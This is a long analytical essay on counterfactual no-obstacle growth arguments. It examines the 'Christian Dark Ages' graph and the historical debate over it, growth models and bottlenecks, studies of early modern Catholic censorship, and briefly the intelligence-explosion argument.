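# Would progress have been fast without obstacles? Counterfactual growth graphs, from the "Christian Dark Ages" to the intelligence explosion

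## How a no-obstacle argument works

The "Christian Dark Ages" graph, which circulates on the internet, plots Europe's scientific advance. The line climbs through Greece and Rome, drops almost to nothing under Christianity, and begins to climb again about a thousand years later. Its maker blames the Church for the gap, and a viewer who extends the Roman trend across it ends up with a modern world centuries ahead of the real one.

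Many claims in history and economics are no-obstacle arguments. A writer picks something that grew, names an obstacle to its growth, and estimates how much more of it there would be if the obstacle had never existed. The result is a no-obstacle graph, which extends a growth trend as if the obstacle had been absent. The writer attributes the gap between that line and the actual record to the obstacle. People have made such arguments about religious censorship and government regulation, and some now make similar ones about the future of artificial intelligence. These arguments rely on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some fact had been different. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but one can examine what must be true for each step of the argument to hold.

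### The parts of the argument

A graph needs one number for each date, so whoever draws it has to treat progress as a single quantity that means the same in 200 BC as in 1900. That is a reasonable assumption for population or tonnes of iron, but much less so for "science". Merovingian World, a blog on early medieval history, responds to the Dark Ages graph by separating four things that scientific progress might mean: the quantity of observations, the quality of the data and theories, success at the goals people set themselves, and impact on anything else. Early medieval scholars did rather well by their own goals. They needed to know the date of Easter years ahead, and they became good at astronomy because of it. For these centuries, a curve based on the number of manuscripts of observations would differ from one based on the number of theories that scientists still accept.

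Extending the trend requires that growth before the obstacle followed a steady pattern and that the pattern could have continued for a long time. The gap also depends on the low part of the record being accurate. A flat line may mean that little happened or that little evidence survives. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists lost or destroyed material and poor record keeping among the ordinary difficulties of historical work. Naming the obstacle adds a single-cause explanation, which attributes an outcome with many causes to one of them. The line projected without the obstacle holds only if the rest of the world would have stayed the same and no other limit would have held growth back instead.

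### Two kinds of growth

The size of the gap depends largely on the choice of trend. Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes equally long. Something that doubles every hundred years grows by a factor of 1,024 in a thousand years, while something that doubles every two hundred years grows by a factor of only 32. An author who blames an obstacle for a thousand-year standstill can therefore put the loss at either factor, depending on whether they guess that earlier growth ran at 0.7 or 0.35 percent a year. Ancient evidence seems unlikely to settle which guess is right.

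In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size. Suppose a quantity grows by 0.5 percent a year when it stands at 1, by 1 percent when it stands at 2, and by 2 percent when it stands at 4. The first doubling takes 100 years, the second 50, and the third 25, and the total never passes 200 years, however many doublings follow. The quantity in year *t* is 200 / (200 − *t*), which goes to infinity as *t* approaches 200. No real quantity can become infinite, so the formula must fail before year 200, but we can't work out from the formula when it will fail.

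The two curves also give very different verdicts on the same obstacle. Let something halt growth for fifty years, starting in year 100:

| Year | Exponential | Exponential with pause | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic with pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 150 | 2.8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 175 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 195 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 40 | 3.6 |

With exponential growth, the pause lowers output by a constant factor of about 1.4. With hyperbolic growth, the same pause lowers output by a factor of three in year 175 and eleven in year 195, and the factor keeps growing without limit.

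### Bottlenecks and joint causes

Both curves leave out whatever else growth depends on. Suppose a job has ten steps, done one after another, each taking a day, and a machine arrives that does nine of them instantly. The job now takes one day instead of ten, and no improvement to the machine can make it any faster. Most of the benefit comes early. A machine that did the nine steps ten times as fast would cut the job to 1.9 days, making it a little over five times faster, and even infinite speed on those steps would less than double that. The remaining step is now the bottleneck, the input or step that limits output, so improving the others adds little. Much then depends on whether people can find a way round it. Economists speak of weak links when essential tasks substitute poorly for one another.

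The same arithmetic applies to an obstacle. If it accounts for one of the ten days, removing it leaves nine, and the job speeds up by 11 percent. An obstacle can be real and well worth removing even if removing it speeds up the job very little.

A different mistake is to divide the result among its causes. Say that a field yields 1 tonne of grain, and that better seed and irrigation each double the yield, so a farmer with both gets 4 tonnes. Removing either improvement cuts the yield to 2 tonnes, a loss of 2. The two losses add up to 4 tonnes, but the improvements together added only 3. Each loss is correct on its own, but they aren't shares of one total, because both include the extra tonne that exists only when seed and irrigation are combined. A logarithmic scale helps a little, since each improvement then contributes one of two doublings. But people read a no-obstacle graph in units of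 output or in lost years, and the logarithmic method fails when an input is essential, because a field with no water yields nothing, whatever the seed.

Epidemiologists face a related problem when they estimate what share of cancers an exposure causes. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which one exposure doubles the risk for a fifth of the population, another triples it for three tenths, and nobody has both. The usual formula attributes 17 percent of cases to the first and 37.5 percent to the second, about 54 percent in all, but the two together account for only 44 percent. The sum is too high because the formula compares each exposure with a total that leaves out the cases due to the other, not because the exposures have a joint effect. Such shares can even add up to more than 100 percent of cases. Similarly, if two historians each blame a different obstacle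 for most of the same gap, their shares will add up to more than the gap, but this does not show that either has misjudged what removing that obstacle would have done.

### What the imagined change leaves in place

Anyone who blames an obstacle for slow progress is making a counterfactual claim. On the simplest account of causation, which David Lewis developed from a remark by David Hume, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Philosophers now generally agree that this account needs refinement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019). One familiar difficulty is the backup cause. If a stone breaks a window that a second stone would have broken a moment later, the first stone still caused the break, although the window would have broken without it. Obstacles can overlap in a similar way. If a society lacks both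 the freedom to publish and anyone with the money to pay for experiments, lifting only the ban on publishing changes very little.

The harder problem is deciding what to hold fixed. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised it in *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals* (1947), in a form philosophers still discuss. It seems true that a match nobody struck would have lit if someone had struck it, but only given oxygen, a dry match and not too much wind. We cannot hold every other actual fact fixed, because one of those facts is that the match stayed unlit. Goodman suggested keeping the facts that are cotenable with the striking, meaning those that would still hold if someone struck the match. But he saw that a claim about which facts would still hold is itself a counterfactual, so the definition is circular. Most theorists now look to context, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates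 why with an example from W. V. Quine. If Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, he would have used either the atom bomb or catapults, depending on whether we hold fixed his brutality or his arsenal.

In historical arguments, cotenability requires the imagined change to be consistent with everything else the counterfactual holds fixed. *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, by the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2000), shows how easy it is to break this requirement. His example is the claim that if Richard Nixon had won the American election of 1960, he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, because he was more hawkish than John F. Kennedy. But the same hawkish Nixon might well have sent troops to save the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and with Fidel Castro gone there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in. The Dark Ages graph has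 a similar weakness. Patheos' *The Dark Ages* points out that the Church often sponsored medieval science, philosophy and universities. Removing the Church from history would therefore remove this support as well as the Church's censorship.

Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, turned such worries into six tests. A counterfactual should specify clearly what changes and what follows. The connecting principles, the general claims that lead from the change to the result, should be cotenable, meaning that they can hold together with the change and with one another. The change should rewrite as few well-established facts as possible, which rules out giving Napoleon missiles. The fourth and fifth tests are that the principles should fit well-established theory and well-established statistical generalisations. The sixth is that they should have implications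 that can be tested on further evidence. According to a passage quoted in Corfield's *Linear logic, Mozilla Rust?*, the philosopher Jon Elster wanted more than a small rewrite. He required a branching point in real history from which a permitted path leads to the imagined state.

Distance in time makes all of this harder. Lebow imagines someone claiming that if Mozart had lived to sixty-five, a new musical style would have weakened Romanticism, made nationalism milder and so prevented the world wars. If each step has an even chance, five steps give the conclusion a probability of 3 percent, and eight give it less than half a percent. A defender of a no-obstacle graph can fairly reply that science only needed to get further by some path or other, and Lebow asks authors to say whether they mean a specific alternative world or a set of them. A set is much more probable than any one of its members,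 but it is also much vaguer, and a vague "further ahead" does not justify drawing a line at a definite height on a graph. Large changes also do not always last. Lebow cites two historians of the Spanish Armada, Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker, who think that Spain could have conquered England in 1588 but that the English would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon afterwards.

Lebow finds several of the six tests too strict, since history and the social sciences have few if any established theories for a counterfactual to fit. The criteria he offers instead weed out poor counterfactuals but don't prove good ones. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, objects to the demand for cotenability with the example of a bacteria culture that doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. If there had been 8,000 bacteria instead of 4,000, there would clearly have been 16,000 an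 hour later, even though the doubling rule makes 8,000 impossible at that hour. The objection works for a single step because the rule stays in force and nothing else in the dish matters. Both assumptions are in dispute when a counterfactual covers several centuries of human history.

Expert judgement cannot easily fill this gap. Lebow reports an experiment in which he and Tetlock asked foreign-policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and also when every more violent end became impossible. These questions are logically the same, but the experts saw substantially more room for chance when asked about the alternatives. A graph that invites viewers to picture an alternative world may well therefore make that world seem closer to happening than it was. Later evidence is a better check where it is available. Gill, Trachtenberg and their co-authors, including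 Tetlock, want historians to write down what they expect to find in closed files and score their predictions when the archives open. This method cannot score the counterfactual itself, because there are no records of a Europe without the Church. But it could test claims about what censors actually stopped, because real documents could publicly show those claims to be wrong.

### Four questions

Four questions come out of this, and they apply to any no-obstacle argument, whatever the obstacle.

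1. What does the graph measure? If the answer is a single number for something as mixed as science, a different and equally reasonable choice of number may make the gap shrink or vanish.

2. Did places without the obstacle do better? The extended line stands in for a world that nobody can visit, and a real place that lacked the obstacle is usually better evidence than a ruler laid along a trend. The Dark Ages graph leaves out the Islamic world, as Patheos complains, during centuries when a great deal was happening there. Such places differ in other respects too, so the comparison seldom settles the matter alone.

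3. Is the imagined change consistent? This is cotenability again. One has to ask what else would have gone if the obstacle had gone, and what would have had to be different earlier for it never to have appeared.

4. What would have limited progress next? Some other step was the next slowest, and unless the author can say what it was and how slow, the height of the new line is a guess.

An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems that improve AI. The argument for expecting one has the same form, applied to the future. Something has been growing, such as the abilities of AI systems or the efficiency of their algorithms, and the obstacle to faster growth is that human researchers are few and take years to train. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, the argument goes, the number of researchers can grow as fast as the number of computers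 to run them on, and progress speeds up. If better systems are also better researchers, the percentage growth rate may rise with the level already reached, which is the hyperbolic case. Forecasters have one advantage over the maker of the Dark Ages graph because companies are working to remove the obstacle, and forecasters can examine the other inputs to AI research, such as chips and the time that experiments take, beforehand.

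## The graph that blames Christianity for a thousand lost years

The Dark Ages graph plots "scientific advancement" against time. Labels divide the curve into Egyptian, Greek, Roman, "Christian Dark Ages", Renaissance, Enlightenment and modern science. Jim Walker, who ran the freethinkers' website NoBeliefs.com, published the graph, and the title of his essay on the subject includes "the Hole Left by the Christian Dark Ages". If you slide the right-hand side of the curve left until it meets the Roman part, the hole closes. The physics of 1900 then arrives in about 900, and our century has the science we would otherwise expect around the year 3000.

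Accepting the graph means accepting that Europe declined, that Christianity caused the decline, and that modern science would otherwise have come a thousand years earlier. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

### Where the graph came from

It is uncertain who first drew the graph. In June 2007, members of a strategy-game forum were already arguing about a graph labelled "Christian Dark Ages" in a thread called *Is this graph correct?* (2007). But one member mentioned dark ages that ran from before 1000 to 1400, which doesn't match Walker's version well, so they may have been looking at a different drawing. In the comments on Quodlibeta's *Return of the Dark Ages* (2010), one reader was confident that the graph came from the blog Common Sense Atheism, while another couldn't tell whether Walker had made it or found it. The medieval historian Eleanor Janega passes on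 another story in Going Medieval's *There’s no such thing as the ‘Dark Ages’, but OK* (2017). According to people who watched her argue about the graph online, it originally showed the knowledge lost when the Library of Alexandria burned, and somebody later changed the label. None of these accounts comes with proof, but if Janega's is right, people have used the same curve to blame two different causes.

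Walker's essay drew a reply from Mike Flynn, a science fiction writer who had read widely in medieval history for a novel set in the fourteenth century. Walker responded, and Flynn replied again on 27 December in *Return of the Age of Unreason* (TOF Spot, 2009). He complained that Walker used "Dark Ages" for the whole medieval period up to wherever he wished the Renaissance had begun, so that any medieval achievement Walker liked became a Renaissance one. A week later Richard Carrier, an atheist and historian of the ancient world, joined in. Carrier shares Walker's general view of the period, but in *Flynn's Pile of Boners* (Carrier, 2010) he called Walker's essay "wildly erroneous" and advised people to read neither man. By 5 January Walker had replaced his graph.

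### An older story

The idea of a dark interval between antiquity and a better age began with a Christian. In 1343, according to Armarium Magnus (2009), the Italian poet Petrarch wrote that he hoped later generations would leave the present darkness and return to an earlier radiance. He was thinking mainly of Latin literature and the greatness of Rome. The phrase "dark age" comes from Cardinal Caesar Baronius, who used it in a volume of his Church history from about 1602. He meant only the 160 years or so after the Carolingian dynasty ended in 888, and he called them dark "for their lack of writers", meaning that historians had few written sources. He also thought the period harsh and wicked, and for that he called it an age of iron and lead.

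English Protestants then broadened the term "Dark Ages" in the seventeenth century to cover the medieval period generally, and it became an insult. This account comes from *The Great Myths 15* on History for Atheists, a blog where Tim O'Neill, himself an atheist, corrects other atheists' history. By the eighteenth century, Edward Gibbon could write of the "rubbish of the Dark Ages". Two Americans later recast the story as a long war between religion and science, John William Draper in *History of the Conflict Between Religion and Science* (1874) and Andrew Dickson White in *A History of the Warfare of Science with Theology in Christendom* (1896). Flynn says that historians don't take White seriously and that his book contains many invented facts. O'Neill adds that historians of science gave up the general thesis of conflict about a century ago.

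Carl Sagan brought the story to television in 1980. In *Cosmos*, science begins with the Ionians, Greeks of the eastern Aegean who looked for natural causes, and reaches its height at Alexandria. It ends with the loss of the library and the murder of the mathematician Hypatia by a Christian mob. Sagan thought that if the Ionian approach had prevailed, humanity might have saved ten or twenty centuries, and the book of the series includes a timeline of great thinkers with an empty millennium in the middle. Christadelphian Evolution (2017) holds him responsible for establishing both the gap and the Hypatia story in popular culture, and History for Atheists' *The Great Myths 13* (2021) reports that people on atheist forums still post his contrast between medieval darkness and classical light. Unlike Walker, Sagan also blamed Plato and the Pythagoreans for despising experiment, and slavery for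 making manual work shameful. These causes predate Christianity by centuries.

The loss of the Library of Alexandria makes a poor turning point. Carrier points out that nobody knows when or how the main library ended. Julius Caesar's fire burned only some warehouses on the docks, and there is evidence that the library survived into the fourth and fifth centuries. Christians did burn the Serapeum, which housed a daughter library, in the late fourth century, but Carrier does not think they burned it because of its books.

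### Putting a unit on the axis

A curve of "scientific advancement" needs a unit, and the obvious choice is to count something, such as discoveries. A writer at ideonexus proposes putting a list of discoveries into a spreadsheet and says that the plotted line would bottom out between 100 and 1300. The writer meant this as a point against Christianity and Islam, but the low begins in pagan Rome, two centuries before the first Christian emperor.

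Walker's replacement graph counted inventions by period, apparently using a list by Flynn. A reader at Quodlibeta noticed that it showed antiquity with ten times as many inventions as the world after 1650, and put the Enlightenment and the industrial age at half the level of the Dark Ages and the Renaissance. Flynn had compiled the list to show what medieval people invented, so it naturally contained few later inventions.

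The list itself had about seventy entries, from watermills and spectacles to double-entry bookkeeping. Carrier went through it and left medieval Christians with four: the escapement clock, spectacles, the elliptical arch and the mean speed theorem, which states that a steadily accelerating body covers the same distance as one moving at its average speed. He gave 44 to the Romans, seven to Muslims or the Chinese and six to later centuries, and set aside another seven because the evidence can't show whether antiquity had them. (He also counts the separation of church and state twice, so the total isn't quite right.)

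Some of these decisions could easily have gone the other way. Carrier counts the Roman fish sauce *garum* as pickled herring. Walker made a similar claim about Greek fish relish, and Flynn replied that the relish was an appetiser, while pickling let Baltic fishermen ship their catch long distances and feed many people. Carrier gives western Christians a quarter of a point for windmills, because someone seems to have heard of the Muslim kind and built one from Roman parts. Carrier and Flynn both think an invention should count only if it led to something. Flynn dismisses a famous Chinese mechanical clock on these grounds, because it remained a single machine in the emperor's service until someone took it apart, and Carrier does the same with the mean speed theorem, which nobody put to scientific use before the Scientific Revolution.

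Dates matter as much as definitions. Carrier starts the Renaissance in about 1300, which puts most of the best medieval natural philosophy in the Renaissance. A commenter at Quodlibeta observed that this also makes the Black Death a Renaissance epidemic. Flynn had limited the Dark Age proper to the years 500–800. Those dates exclude almost everyone a critic might want to compare with Galen or Ptolemy, but also nearly everyone Flynn himself had named as a medieval scientist.

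A count of discoveries misses most of what scholars were doing in those earliest centuries. In the sixth century, Bishop Gregory of Tours wrote a treatise on the stars so that the clergy could keep the hours of worship (Merovingian World, 2019). In the eighth, the Northumbrian monk Bede constructed a calendar by combining Roman books with some observation of his own, and Merovingian World (2018) credits him with giving lasting form to a Europe-wide debate about chronology. The 2018 post also objects that the curve shouldn't fall to the bottom of the graph, because medieval scholars preserved and developed part of Roman science.

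### When the decline began

Economic remains are a firmer measure, but of economic activity rather than science. Smelting releases lead dust, some of which settles on Greenland and stays in the ice, so each layer gives a rough idea of how much metal Europe was producing. Shipwrecks give a similar indication of trade. The table gives the dates and proportions Carrier reads from charts of four such measures. The last is an index of consumption in Greece by the historian Josiah Ober.

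| Measure | Roman level | First large fall | Lowest level | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in Greenland ice | High from 150 BC to AD 150, with a spike in about AD 50 | Third century | Under a quarter of the Roman average | Third-century level by 1450 |
| Shipwrecks | High from 150 BC to AD 150 | About half by 250 | A sixteenth or less of the Roman average | Not by 1450 |
| Share of Italians living in cities | About 20 percent | Fourth century | Under 10 percent | Fourteenth century |
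| Consumption in Greece | Half the level before Roman rule | About half the Roman level by the fourth century | About a fifth of the Roman level | Not even half the Roman level before the nineteenth century |

Constantine became the first emperor to favour Christianity in 312, Theodosius made it the official religion in 380, and the last emperor in the West fell in 476. Lead and shipping had already dropped heavily while the emperors were still pagan, and Carrier attributes the fall in Greek consumption to the same third-century crisis, when civil war nearly broke up the empire. Only the Italian cities began to decline at about the time of Constantine. All the measures fell much further after the fourth century and stayed low until about 1000. They support a deep and long decline, but most of them started falling too early for Christian rule to have triggered it.

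These measures aren't equally reliable. Wreck counts are comparable across centuries only if the same share of ships sinks in each one and divers are equally likely to find them, but a heap of clay wine jars on the seabed is far easier to spot than the remains of a ship that carried barrels or sacks. Lead mostly tracks mining and smelting, so it would also fall if governments struck fewer silver coins. Carrier goes too far when he treats the fall in the urban share as proof that the population halved and tens of millions starved. If a fifth of ten million people live in towns and half of the townspeople move to farms, the urban share halves without anyone dying. The population of the western empire very probably did shrink, but showing that requires separate evidence.

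The economist Angus Maddison's estimates for western Europe include figures for the year 1 and the year 1000 but nothing in between, so they cannot date a decline to any particular century or tie it to a change of religion. A chart of them, reproduced in *Was there a Dark Age in Europe?* (Hicks, 2025), seems to confirm the picture, but the sharp decline it shows until about 1000 is only a line joining those two figures.

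Books followed a different course. In a chart Janega reproduces, manuscript copying surges in the ninth century, under the Carolingian kings, drops back, and then rises strongly from the twelfth. Such counts depend on what has survived. An early medieval historian replying to her post notes that the Merovingian kings of the Franks wrote their charters on imported papyrus, which lasts less well than parchment, so their government looks less literate than it was. Still, the ninth-century surge came while lead and shipping were near their lowest, so scholarship could revive in a poor economy.

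### Collapse or transformation

Historians disagree about how bad the decline was, though not in the graph's terms. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins argued that it was a real catastrophe in which long-distance trade and public works broke down. O'Neill retells his comparison of a second-century Briton, who had underfloor heating and drank Rhineland wine from jars made in Spain, with a sixth-century descendant who drank ale in a smoky thatched hall. Ward-Perkins was reacting against a generation of scholarship that emphasized continuity. The best-known work of that kind, Peter Brown's *The Rise of Western Christendom* (1995), treats the years from 200 to 1000 as one long transformation with no sharp break when the western empire fell.

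O'Neill answers that it depends on when, where and for whom. Many of Ward-Perkins's examples come from the edges of the empire, where the army and its supply system had sustained Roman life. A Gallic peasant of the third century might pay up to a third of his income in tax, largely to fund an army that was often fighting civil wars. His descendant under the Merovingians paid none. There is also some evidence that average height rose in the early Middle Ages. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the period simply terrible, but a weaker one to Ward-Perkins, because a peasant who is better off without tax collectors can still live in a world with far less trade, fewer craftsmen and fewer people free to study.

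Janega's reply to one of her readers has a similar weakness. The reader offered a moderate version of the story, in which war wrecked the western economy, a smaller surplus supported less learning, and both recovered from the twelfth century onward. She answered that medievalists reject this because it assumes cities and a Roman-style slave state are better than local rule in a farming society. But the reader's argument doesn't need that judgement, since someone who detests Roman slavery can still conclude that post-Roman Gaul could support fewer astronomers.

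### What Christians did and failed to do

Carrier's version of the charge is much more careful than Walker's. He argues that civil war, social collapse and invasion ruined the Roman West, and that Christians "just didn't fix anything after it got broken". In his account, they lost interest in science because it did nothing for salvation and sometimes encouraged heresy, and they gave their time and parchment to other books. He says they had no plan to destroy it.

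His best example is a manuscript of Archimedes. In the thirteenth century, monks in the Greek East scraped off the text and wrote prayers over it. Walker saw an attempt to suppress calculus, and Flynn supposed that the monks were reusing a scratch copy at a time when the complete works were in circulation. Carrier thinks both are wrong. He argues that perhaps only two other manuscripts of Archimedes existed by then, neither of which had everything in this one, and that the monks had no use for mathematics. He points to the many surviving copies of the Bible and of theological works as proof that Christians had the means to save more science than they did. His estimate that they kept less than 5 percent of ancient science is a guess, which assumes that a hundred important scientists each wrote a fifth as much as the physician Galen.

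The example is persuasive about priorities, and the argument it supports doesn't require anyone to have acted maliciously. But it doesn't show what would have happened to the books without the monasteries, which did most of the copying in the Latin West after the empire's schools and private libraries had gone. If Europe had suffered the same collapse without them, it would have needed another group of literate people with land, leisure and a reason to copy old texts, and Carrier doesn't say who that would have been. He asserts that the recovery would have taken less than a century if Christianity had been any use, but he gives no example of a society that recovered so quickly from a comparable collapse.

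O'Neill's main argument against blaming the Church is that the decline came while the Church was relatively weak. Its wealth and influence peaked between roughly the eleventh and the thirteenth century, when western Europe had an economic boom, new technology and a revival of natural philosophy, the reasoned study of nature that preceded modern science. Walker's graph would lead one to expect the reverse. But the timing doesn't show that the Church caused the revival, because a growing economy would have enriched the Church as well.

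There is more direct evidence that the Church supported learning. In a passage that At the Turn of the Tide (2012) reprints, Flynn notes that nearly two thirds of the medieval universities held papal charters and that students had to take a degree heavy in logic and natural philosophy before they could begin theology, law or medicine. Many leading figures were monks or friars, and TIME mentions that Robert Grosseteste and Thomas Bradwardine rose to be bishops or archbishops. The historian Edward Grant argued in *The Foundations of Modern Science in the Middle Ages* (1996) that the work of such people was essential to what came later, and James Hannam made the same case for general readers in *God's Philosophers* (2009). O'Neill goes as far as to say that nobody in the Middle Ages got into theological trouble for anything we would call scientific. That is a little too clean. In 1277 the bishop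 of Paris condemned 219 propositions, some of which came from Aristotle's physics. (Economists have measured what the Church's censors did in later centuries, when they had printed books to deal with.)

Carrier argues that attending university lectures on nature made nobody a scientist, and that the teaching was backward even by ancient standards. He quotes the anatomist Vesalius, who was still complaining in the sixteenth century that professors recited from books about dissections they had never performed. Carrier and Hannam agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that Gerbert of Aurillac, the best-informed Latin scholar of the late tenth century, knew far less astronomy than the ancients had. Gerbert became pope in 999, which fits a Church that had lost the ancient books much better than one determined to suppress astronomy.

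### The missing thousand years

Even if everything Carrier says about neglect is true, it gives no reason to believe that modern science was delayed by a thousand years. Carrier dates the decline from the fourth century and says that in the fifteenth, Europe picked up where it had left off. That is a defensible estimate of how long western Europe took to regain ancient knowledge, although O'Neill would put the revival much earlier. But it measures a delay to modern science only if Roman science was on course for a breakthrough when Christianity arrived.

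Carrier makes a good case that Roman science was livelier than its reputation. Ptolemy, Galen and the engineer Hero all worked under the empire, educated Romans read Greek, and crowds turned out for popular lectures on science. But he also says that progress held up only until the third century, when, in his words, "everything went to hell". If so, removing Christianity from history leaves that crisis in place, along with the civil wars and the invasions that followed. The extended Roman trend requires someone to remove those as well, and by then the graph has stopped being about Christianity. (Whether Roman industry could have kept growing in peacetime is another question again.)

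The graph covers only western Europe, so other parts of the world offer a partial test of whether Christianity held science back. China was not Christian, and Janega considers it massively more advanced than Europe in both the ancient and the medieval period. The Islamic world had the Greek texts and added to them, and according to TIME, it was the source of Europe's most advanced science for most of the Middle Ages. Neither produced a scientific revolution. Carrier regards Chinese achievements as brilliant technology without scientific method, and Muslim ones before 1300 as mostly recoveries of ancient work. Even if he underrates them, the absence of Christianity was not enough to produce a scientific revolution. If he is right, both civilisations lacked modern science for reasons unconnected with the Church, and something similar could have held Rome back.

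Byzantium, the eastern half of the empire, was Christian throughout, continued to use Greek, and did not collapse as the west did. Carrier says it made no scientific advances in a thousand years. That counts against blaming the western stagnation entirely on barbarians, and it is the best evidence for his view that Christian attitudes mattered. It also shows that having the ancient books was not enough to produce scientific progress.

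Flynn and Carrier also disagree about what the Scientific Revolution drew on. Flynn borrows from the historian Peter Dear a list of features that distinguish seventeenth-century science, including recorded experiments, mathematics as the main tool for understanding nature, and cooperative research. Flynn and Grant think that medieval scholars laid the foundations for these. Carrier replies that Copernicus and Galileo were taking up ancient ideas. Both views could be partly true, but to the extent that Grant is right, we can't remove the medieval Church from history and assume that the Scientific Revolution would still have happened, only earlier.

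The revolution could also have failed after it began. *Nice and Smooth, Except Not*, a post on a University of Turku blog, quotes the historian H. Floris Cohen, who says the movement was in danger of losing momentum for good in the seventeenth century, until a new political climate and a new ideology of useful knowledge revived it by the early 1660s. The post also expresses doubt that an earlier revolution would have taken us into space by now, since people with the same knowledge might have wanted to use it for something else.

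A smaller claim still holds. As Carrier says, contact between Latin Europe and the Greek East never broke, so western scholars could have obtained the missing books long before they did. If the twelfth-century translation effort had begun in the ninth century, Latin readers would have had Euclid and Ptolemy three hundred years sooner. It is hard to guess what they would have done with these works, because scholars in Constantinople had been able to read both authors all along.

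## What studies of religious censorship have measured

The best evidence that a church slowed science comes from centuries after the period marked as the Dark Ages on the graph. After the Protestant Reformation began in 1517, Catholic rulers and clergy tried to stop it from spreading, a campaign known as the Counter-Reformation. The pope founded the Roman Inquisition, a network of courts across Italy, in 1542. The University of Paris issued the first formal index of forbidden books in 1544, and Rome followed in 1559. Because courts kept records, censors published their lists and printers dated their books, economists can compare people and places within the censors' reach with others outside it, which nobody can do for the sixth century.

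### What Italian scholars published

For *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (2023), Blasutto and de la Croix collected data on about 2,900 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They recorded which scholars had any work censored by the Church, and counted the editions of each scholar's work that library catalogues list today. The table gives the median number of editions per scholar.

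| | 1400–69 | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–79 | 1680–1749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 72 | 93 | 73 | 40 | 27 |
| Britain and Ireland | 15 | 77 | 146 | 210 | 137 |
| Europe as a whole | 27 | 53 | 61 | 59 | 51 |

The early British figures come from very few people, but the Italian decline is clear and starts when the indexes do. The censored authors were also unusually successful. Among scholars of 1470–1539, the median censored author has about 1,200 editions, against 93 for Italian scholars generally. By 1680–1749 the gap had narrowed to about 170 against 27. Blasutto and de la Croix think the ablest people had moved to safer subjects, as the Roman mathematician Michelangelo Ricci did when he took up canon law.

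A fall that coincides with censorship could still have other causes, so they built a model to simulate Italy without it. Each generation reads the books that the last one left, keeps the best ideas and adds its own. Some books comply with Church teaching and others are "revolutionary", such as those that defend atoms or a moving Earth. Printers choose whichever project looks better. If *m* is the revolutionary share in one generation, *m′* the share in the next and *β* the fraction of revolutionary books that the censors remove, then

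*m′* / (1 − *m′*) = (1 − *β*) × (*m* / (1 − *m*))²

Without censors, the share grows towards 100 percent if it starts above one half and shrinks towards zero if it starts below. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that the censors removed 18 percent, which raises the tipping point to 55 percent. They put the Italian share at 52 percent in 1470–1539. In their simulation, it therefore falls to 29 percent by 1680–1749 with censorship, but rises to 62 percent without it.

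The main result is that without censorship, average log publications per scholar would have been 43 percent higher in 1680–1749, with a range of 27 to 59 percent across alternative versions. Because the 43 percent applies to a logarithm, the implied increase in publications is much larger. The average log rises from 4.2 to 6.0, so a typical scholar would have had about six times as many publications. (The real average was only 3.4, and a 43 percent increase from there would mean a little over four times as many.) About half the effect comes from missing books and half from authors who switched to compliant work. By comparison, average log publications would have been 12 percent higher if Italian incomes had not fallen by a fifth. Removing both obstacles adds 78 percent, which is more than the sum of the separate gains, as expected when causes multiply.

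This is a very large effect, and it depends on Italy having started so near the tipping point. The same equation implies that such books would have died out even without censorship if the revolutionary share had been 49 percent instead of 52. Nobody can observe that share directly, so Blasutto and de la Croix infer it from the proportion of scholars whom the Church censored, roughly one in ten. The measure of output is also partly circular, because a banned author lost reprints as well as readers. In the model's favour, it roughly reproduces the rise of British publishing when Blasutto and de la Croix set censorship to zero, although they first had to lower the initial stock of knowledge to fit the British figure for 1470–1539.

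### Scientists who left

In 1571 the Inquisition threatened to arrest Niccolò Buccella, a surgeon who dissected corpses with his students in Padua. He fled and eventually became physician to the king of Poland. *Science under Inquisition* (Dewitte, Drago and colleagues, 2023) uses his case to explain why simply comparing Italy with the rest of Europe would mislead. When a scientist moves from Padua to Kraków, Italy's count falls by one and Poland's rises by one, so the gap widens by two even though the number of scientists in Europe hasn't changed.

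They instead modelled how talented people chose both a career and a place to live, using 11,550 notable Europeans born between 1454 and 1618 and leaving out the lands under the Spanish Inquisition. They estimate that 13.9 percent of notable Italians would have been scientists without the Roman Inquisition, compared with 10.6 percent under it, a loss of 24 percent. Fear drove scientists away, which left the next generation with fewer people to learn from. More surprisingly, they estimate that the share was also lower in the rest of Europe, at 11.3 percent instead of 12.2, because Italy trained fewer scientists and eventually had fewer to send abroad. The results hold when the sample includes only Catholic states, so they are less likely to reflect a general difference between Catholics and Protestants. The main weakness is that the model keeps wages fixed when the Inquisition is removed, although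 a larger supply of scientists might have lowered their pay and discouraged some people from becoming scientists.

### Forbidden authors and their printers

The evidence is cleaner on the narrower question of whether the bans worked at all. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) matches the sixteenth-century indexes with a catalogue of all known books printed in Europe up to 1650. It compares forbidden authors with permitted ones before and after each ban, allowing for lasting differences between authors and between cities. After the Paris index of 1544, the number of books by forbidden authors fell by more than two thirds relative to books by permitted authors. The Roman index of 1559 condemned about a thousand writings, more than half of which contained nothing against religion but were by authors who had left the Catholic faith.

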